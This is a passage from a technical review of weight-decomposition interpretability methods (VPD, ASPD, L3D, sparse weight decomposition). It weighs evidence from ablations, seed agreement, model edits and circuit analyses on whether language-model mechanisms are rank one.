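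The ranks used for L3D were also largely arbitrary, and Chrisman and colleagues hope that theoretical work on rank, compressibility and interference will provide better guidance. In the example with exact eigenvalues, the ranks don't have to be chosen, because the number of times an eigenvalue repeats is the rank of its block. But with noisy data, the eigenvalues might be 2.03, 1.98 and 1.01. Someone would then have to decide whether the first two are close enough to belong to one block, much as someone has to choose how often two subcomponents must coincide by setting α.

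## What decompositions of language models show about rank

The broadest evidence about rank in a language model comes from a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed with VPD. They split its 24 non-embedding matrices into as many as 38,912 rank-one pieces. By the end of training, 9,972 pieces were live, and the model used an average of 205 of them at each position in a text.

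### How much of the model the pieces reproduce

Bushnaq and colleagues measured the model's prediction loss with different sets of pieces switched on, always leaving out the leftover matrix Δ. For comparison, they found how far into training the original model reached the same loss.

| Pieces left on | Loss | Share of training compute needed for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
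| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The important pieces alone therefore work as a language model, but noticeably worse than the original. Random masks hurt performance less because they leave the other pieces partly on.

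Adversarial masks change the output far more. After 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, the KL divergence from the original model's output was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320, when the altered model gave practically no probability to the tokens the original expected. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces can therefore destroy the model's behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues don't aim for complete robustness, but they suspect a much more robust decomposition is possible.

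They also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. With equal numbers of active units, VPD did better than transcoders trained layer by layer, the usual method. Transcoders trained on the model's final output could beat VPD under the conditions they were trained for, with a loss increase of 0.23 against 0.42. But when transcoders trained on the original activations received inputs containing errors from earlier layers, their loss increase rose to between 2.9 and 3.5, while VPD's stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every test. This suggests that VPD's pieces are parts of the original computation rather than a substitute for it. The comparison is not evidence about rank, because a unit of an ordinary transcoder also has one read direction and one write direction.

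### A loose upper limit on rank

The number of pieces in use limits the rank of the model's mechanisms. If an input needs all of a rank-r mechanism in one matrix, at least r pieces of that matrix must be important. The model uses an average of 205 pieces per position, or about 8.5 per matrix, although each matrix could have a rank of up to 768. Layer 1 uses only 18.9 pieces per position across its six matrices, so it cannot contain anything like the output matrix of the compressed-computation model, a rank-50 block in use on every input. Layer 3 uses 92 pieces per position and could contain one. These counts would allow mechanisms of rank two to eight almost anywhere in the model.

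This limit is only as reliable as the ablation tests behind it, and a stricter test would find more pieces important. For example, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the pieces the model needs to close an angle bracket. When they searched without an adversary, 14 pieces were enough, but adversarial masks could then destroy the prediction. When they included an adversary, they found a graph of 162 pieces for a similar prediction two tokens earlier in the same text.

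The bracket example also contains possible rank-two mechanisms. Two pieces of layer 2's value matrix, v:121 and v:484, share a component with a piece from layer 1, and all three matter mainly on left angle brackets. Another component has four pieces, at least two of them in the same value matrix, which respond to angle brackets, curly brackets, opening quotation marks and the start of links. Sharing a component only means that the pieces often coincide, so these could be two rank-two mechanisms or several rank-one mechanisms that respond to similar text.

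### Coherent pieces and a stable count

Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether single pieces have a coherent meaning, using the same kind of intruder test as Cao and colleagues. VPD scored about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer, and better than transcoders trained on the final output. To get these scores, they had to count a piece as active only when its importance was above 0.1. This filter is reasonable because dropping the weaker importances raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95.

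A coherent piece can be only part of a mechanism, so the two pieces for left angle brackets could each pass the intruder test whether or not they together form one mechanism.

The number of live pieces also stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many pieces available (19,456 to 155,648). These counts include any piece active at least once per million tokens, so they aren't comparable with the 9,972 above. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all of their units whether they had 4,000 or 32,000.

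The stable count is good evidence that VPD doesn't keep producing narrower pieces as its capacity grows, but it isn't evidence that the pieces are the right size. SPD's count for the identity matrix in the toy model was also stable, although neither of the two pieces was a mechanism by itself. Similarly, VPD would produce about 7,000 live pieces at every capacity whether the model had 7,000 rank-one mechanisms or 3,500 rank-two mechanisms.

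A second check gives only limited evidence that VPD's pieces don't split. Bushnaq and colleagues matched units between small and large decompositions, counting two as a match if their write directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57 percent of units had more than one match in the larger one, which suggests that they had split. For VPD, the figure was only 2.7 percent. But VPD's write directions often differ between runs even with the same number of pieces, and the best matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.48. Many pieces therefore probably had no match, and the check can't count such pieces as split.

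### One of six emoticon pieces

A more direct test of a single piece is to change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as the surprised face ":o", by predicting "o" after the colon. In layer 2's MLP output matrix, they found six pieces that respond almost exclusively to the first character of an emoticon. They needed pieces this specific because most colons have nothing to do with emoticons, so they couldn't change what the model does after every colon.

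They chose one of these, with read direction v and write direction u, and changed the matrix to

W′ = W − (u + αô)vᵀ

where ô is a vector of length one in the direction that makes the model predict "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. This removes the old write direction and puts −αô in its place. The minus sign is there because the piece's reading v·x is negative on emoticons. With α = 3 and a reading of −2, the edited piece adds 6ô to the activations.

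The edit made "o" much more likely after the start of an emoticon. To judge its side effects, Bushnaq and colleagues compared it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by adding a trained low-rank matrix to the original weights. LoRA trained on ten examples disturbed the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less than the manual edit did.

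LoRA's better result doesn't count against the piece, because the researchers edited the piece with the first technique they tried, whereas they trained LoRA for the task. They also admit that they chose this task because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to it.

One matrix contains six such pieces, which is the most interesting fact for the size claim. They may be six mechanisms, perhaps for different eyes or different moods, or parts of one mechanism with a rank of up to six. The edit can't show which, because a strong enough push towards "o" will override whatever the other five pieces write. The experiment confirms that the edited piece's read direction picks out emoticons, but it doesn't test whether the original write direction had a function of its own. Ablating the six pieces separately and together on different emoticons would be more informative.

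Bushnaq and colleagues suggest training a low-rank adaptation whose read or write directions must come from chosen subcomponents. They propose this as future work and report no results. The method could provide evidence about rank if researchers compared how many subcomponents an edit needs to work well.

### Agreement between runs

If the model contains mechanisms of higher rank, their rank-one pieces should vary between random seeds while the sums stay the same. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with five seeds and matched each piece to the most similar one in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions. For whole pieces it was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. The figure for whole pieces is lower because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their directions.

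Comparing groups of components instead of single components raised the average only to 0.32. If the groups were right and arbitrary bases were the main reason for the variation, the sums should have matched almost perfectly.

The result is far from what rank-two mechanisms would produce. Suppose a matrix copies every point in a plane, and each run splits it into two perpendicular pieces at a random angle. The best-matching pieces from two runs would have an average similarity of 0.82, and each run's pieces would add up to the same matrix. Much larger blocks could lower the average for single pieces to 0.28, but with about 8.5 important pieces per matrix, there is little room for many such blocks.

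So most of the variation must have other causes. The groups are also unreliable. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have a range of equally faithful decompositions. If so, there would be no single set of mechanisms whose ranks one could count, which would be a problem for both the size claim and its critics. For comparison, transcoders trained layer by layer reached an average of 0.81, so agreement between runs is possible for methods of this general kind, although agreement alone doesn't make a decomposition faithful.

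Vigouroux and Sharkey found much better agreement when they decomposed the same model for only the numpy and pandas prompts. The read directions from two seeds were highly similar. The write directions in the query and key matrices agreed less well, as expected given their freedom inside a head. They also decomposed the model for each prompt separately and compared the results with the joint decomposition. Of the 77 pieces in the joint decomposition, 69 had a strong match. Of these, 18 matched only in the numpy decomposition, 19 matched only in the pandas one, and the other 32 apparently served both prompts.

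### Narrow data can hide higher ranks

This agreement is limited evidence about rank. The two prompts have three tokens each and begin with the same token, so each matrix receives at most five different activation vectors. Five rank-one pieces can reproduce what a matrix of any rank does to five vectors. A mechanism of rank 20 would therefore appear to have rank five at most in this experiment.

The same limit applies to the 12-block model. Vigouroux and Sharkey ablated pieces one at a time and swapped write directions in pairs, but they used two fixed prompts, which can't show whether those pieces belong to a larger mechanism that also handles other libraries.

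*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* used an equally narrow dataset for GPT-2-small, only the sentences about Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods. These contain about a dozen positions, which sets a similar limit on the ranks that could appear. Christensen and Riggs also interpreted single pieces, except that they suppressed two directions together for Bryant. They tested this suppression on another 100 synthetic facts to make sure its effect wasn't specific to one sentence. They caution that the count of 96 active pieces understates what the model uses, because a head with no active query or key pieces still runs.

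A broader target comes closer to a fair test. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the four-layer model for all text written in CSS, the language that styles web pages. This took about 7 percent of the computation of the full VPD run and returned 1,638 pieces, of which about 90 were important at an average position. A model made of only these pieces stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6. On every other language they tested, the divergence was at least 2, and the model often repeated one token, such as "the" in English.

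The submodel is evidence about the pieces as a group. To interpret individual pieces, the researchers shortlisted those that are often active on CSS but rarely on other text. One piece in the last MLP layer is active on indentation in CSS but not in Python. Ablating such pieces worsened the model's predictions on CSS and left its predictions on other languages unchanged.

A piece that responds only to indentation in CSS seems to combine two conditions in one read direction, as the AND neuron does. Vigouroux and Sharkey suspect that such pieces encode some information about the CSS context, but they leave open how. An earlier layer may have combined the conditions, in which case the piece only reads the result. Either way, the CSS example fits the size claim better than the numpy example does, because CSS code contains many different activation vectors and the decomposition could have returned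 several pieces for this role.

### Larger models and looser requirements

For models with billions of parameters, the evidence comes from methods that drop some of VPD's requirements. Cao and colleagues tested their method, ASPD, on one matrix each from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. ASPD did better than VPD in the intruder test on GPT-2 small and Qwen, as it had on Gemma. With ASPD, the judge was right 68 percent of the time on GPT-2 small and 57 percent on Qwen, compared with 37 percent and 22 percent with VPD. The 22 percent is barely above chance. Counting only importances above 0.1 helped a lot in the four-layer model, but it still left VPD near chance on Gemma and Qwen.

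Part of the gap may come from tuning. Cao and colleagues gave VPD's minimality loss the same weight in all three models, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues describe this weight as one of the most sensitive settings and say it often needs adjusting. But Cao and colleagues also tried adjusting it automatically during training and say this didn't affect their conclusions. Until someone gets VPD to work on a larger model, its evidence for coherent rank-one pieces is limited to small models.

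ASPD's pieces were also useful for editing. In Qwen-3-8B, removing the pieces most closely connected with one feature of the activations changed that feature much more than the others, and the margin was 6.7 times as large as when randomly chosen pieces were removed. For VPD, it was 0.9 times as large. But the edits removed between 1 and 50 pieces per feature, and the 6.7 figure covers all of these sizes, so it doesn't show whether a single rank-one piece is enough to control a feature.

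The number of active pieces in ASPD is not evidence about rank either, because it was fixed in advance at an average of 32 per token, whereas VPD's 205 resulted from training. ASPD also lacks VPD's stricter requirements, so it could use many overlapping pieces to describe a single higher-rank map.

Cao and colleagues then decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 pieces and used the pieces to study a well-known circuit. The circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is the name that appears only once. They interpreted each piece on its own, then linked pieces by how closely one's write direction matches another's read direction. They found an output piece for repeated names in one early head and a piece related to induction in another head. Both pieces feed a later head that helps the model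 avoid the repeated name. Removing one query-key pair from the later head's weights suppressed most of its usual attention pattern.

In the induction head, Cao and colleagues found a pair whose query piece responds to names and whose key piece responds to tokens that follow names. Removing the pair suppresses the head's induction pattern, so the pair is necessary for the pattern. But it can't be sufficient if the head distinguishes between names, because it gives a high score to the token after any name, not just the matching one. Other pieces would have to select the right name. Cao and colleagues mention several pieces that behave alike and that they only partly understand. These could be the remaining parts of a higher-rank match or redundant descriptions of one rank-one mechanism.

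### Rank-one paths with few connections

A rank-one piece of a weight matrix can still connect to almost every input and output coordinate. In GPT-2 small, a rank-one piece of an MLP matrix usually reads from or writes to thousands of coordinates. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, try to limit these connections by approximating a weight matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each column of the first matrix and the matching row of the second form a rank-one path with few connections at either end. Fitting the paths requires only a small sample of the model's activations, or none.

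Yan and colleagues score each path individually by its estimated effect on a task, such as predicting the right pronoun, and select the highest-scoring paths as a circuit. They then test the selected paths as a group. To check whether the circuit is sufficient, they hold all the other paths at their average activation. To check whether it is necessary, they hold the selected paths at their average activation and leave the others unchanged.

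The method scales further than VPD has so far. They applied it to single matrices in models of up to 27 billion parameters, and to all the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small at once, which required some fine-tuning. It reached the same fidelity as the trained alternatives with less than 1 percent of their data. The original VPD did not reproduce the model's behaviour well enough to be included in the circuit comparison, so they used a variant that reconstructs activations instead. Cao and colleagues also had trouble applying the original VPD to other models.

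The most relevant evidence on rank comes from a control experiment in which Yan and colleagues also split matrices exactly into rank-one paths, but without limiting the connections. They conclude that an exact split alone doesn't explain the advantage of their method, and that the sparse connections matter. Since the paths in both versions are rank-one, being rank-one can't explain why a path is a good unit of a circuit. The comparison somewhat favors their method, because they measure the size of a circuit partly by its number of connections, and a path that connects to everything has many by definition.

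Whether a connection is sparse also depends on the coordinates in which a model stores its activations. Rotating these coordinates, and the weights with them, would leave the computation and the rank of every path unchanged but could turn a sparse path into a dense one. The result is therefore better evidence that the method is a practical way to find small circuits than that mechanisms have a natural size. The method also doesn't check whether a path is idle on most inputs, which the working test of elementarity requires.

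### What a comparison of ranks would look like

VPD, targeted decomposition, ASPD and Sparse Weight Decomposition all fix the rank of their pieces at one, and none of the papers that introduce them compares rank-one pieces with pieces of rank two or five in a language model. L3D allows higher ranks, but Chrisman and colleagues compared different ranks only in a toy model. The evidence from language models therefore shows how well rank-one pieces work, but not whether pieces of another rank would work better.

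VPD could be adapted for such a comparison. Each piece would have two read directions, two write directions and one causal importance, and the minimality loss would count each piece twice to keep measuring the total rank in use. If most elementary mechanisms are rank-one, many of these pieces would have to combine two unrelated mechanisms or leave half their capacity unused. Combining unrelated mechanisms would raise the total rank in use above the current 205 per position. If rank-two mechanisms are common, the total should hardly change, and the decomposition should be more robust to adversarial masks, because the adversary could no longer scale the two halves of a mechanism separately.

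An easier test could use the five existing VPD runs with different seeds. One could take pieces of one matrix that are nearly always important together, such as the two for left angle brackets, and check whether another run contains pieces with the same sum but different directions. The published comparison of grouped components can't be used to check this, because it depends on clustering each run correctly first. A few clear cases would show that some of the model's elementary mechanisms have rank above one.
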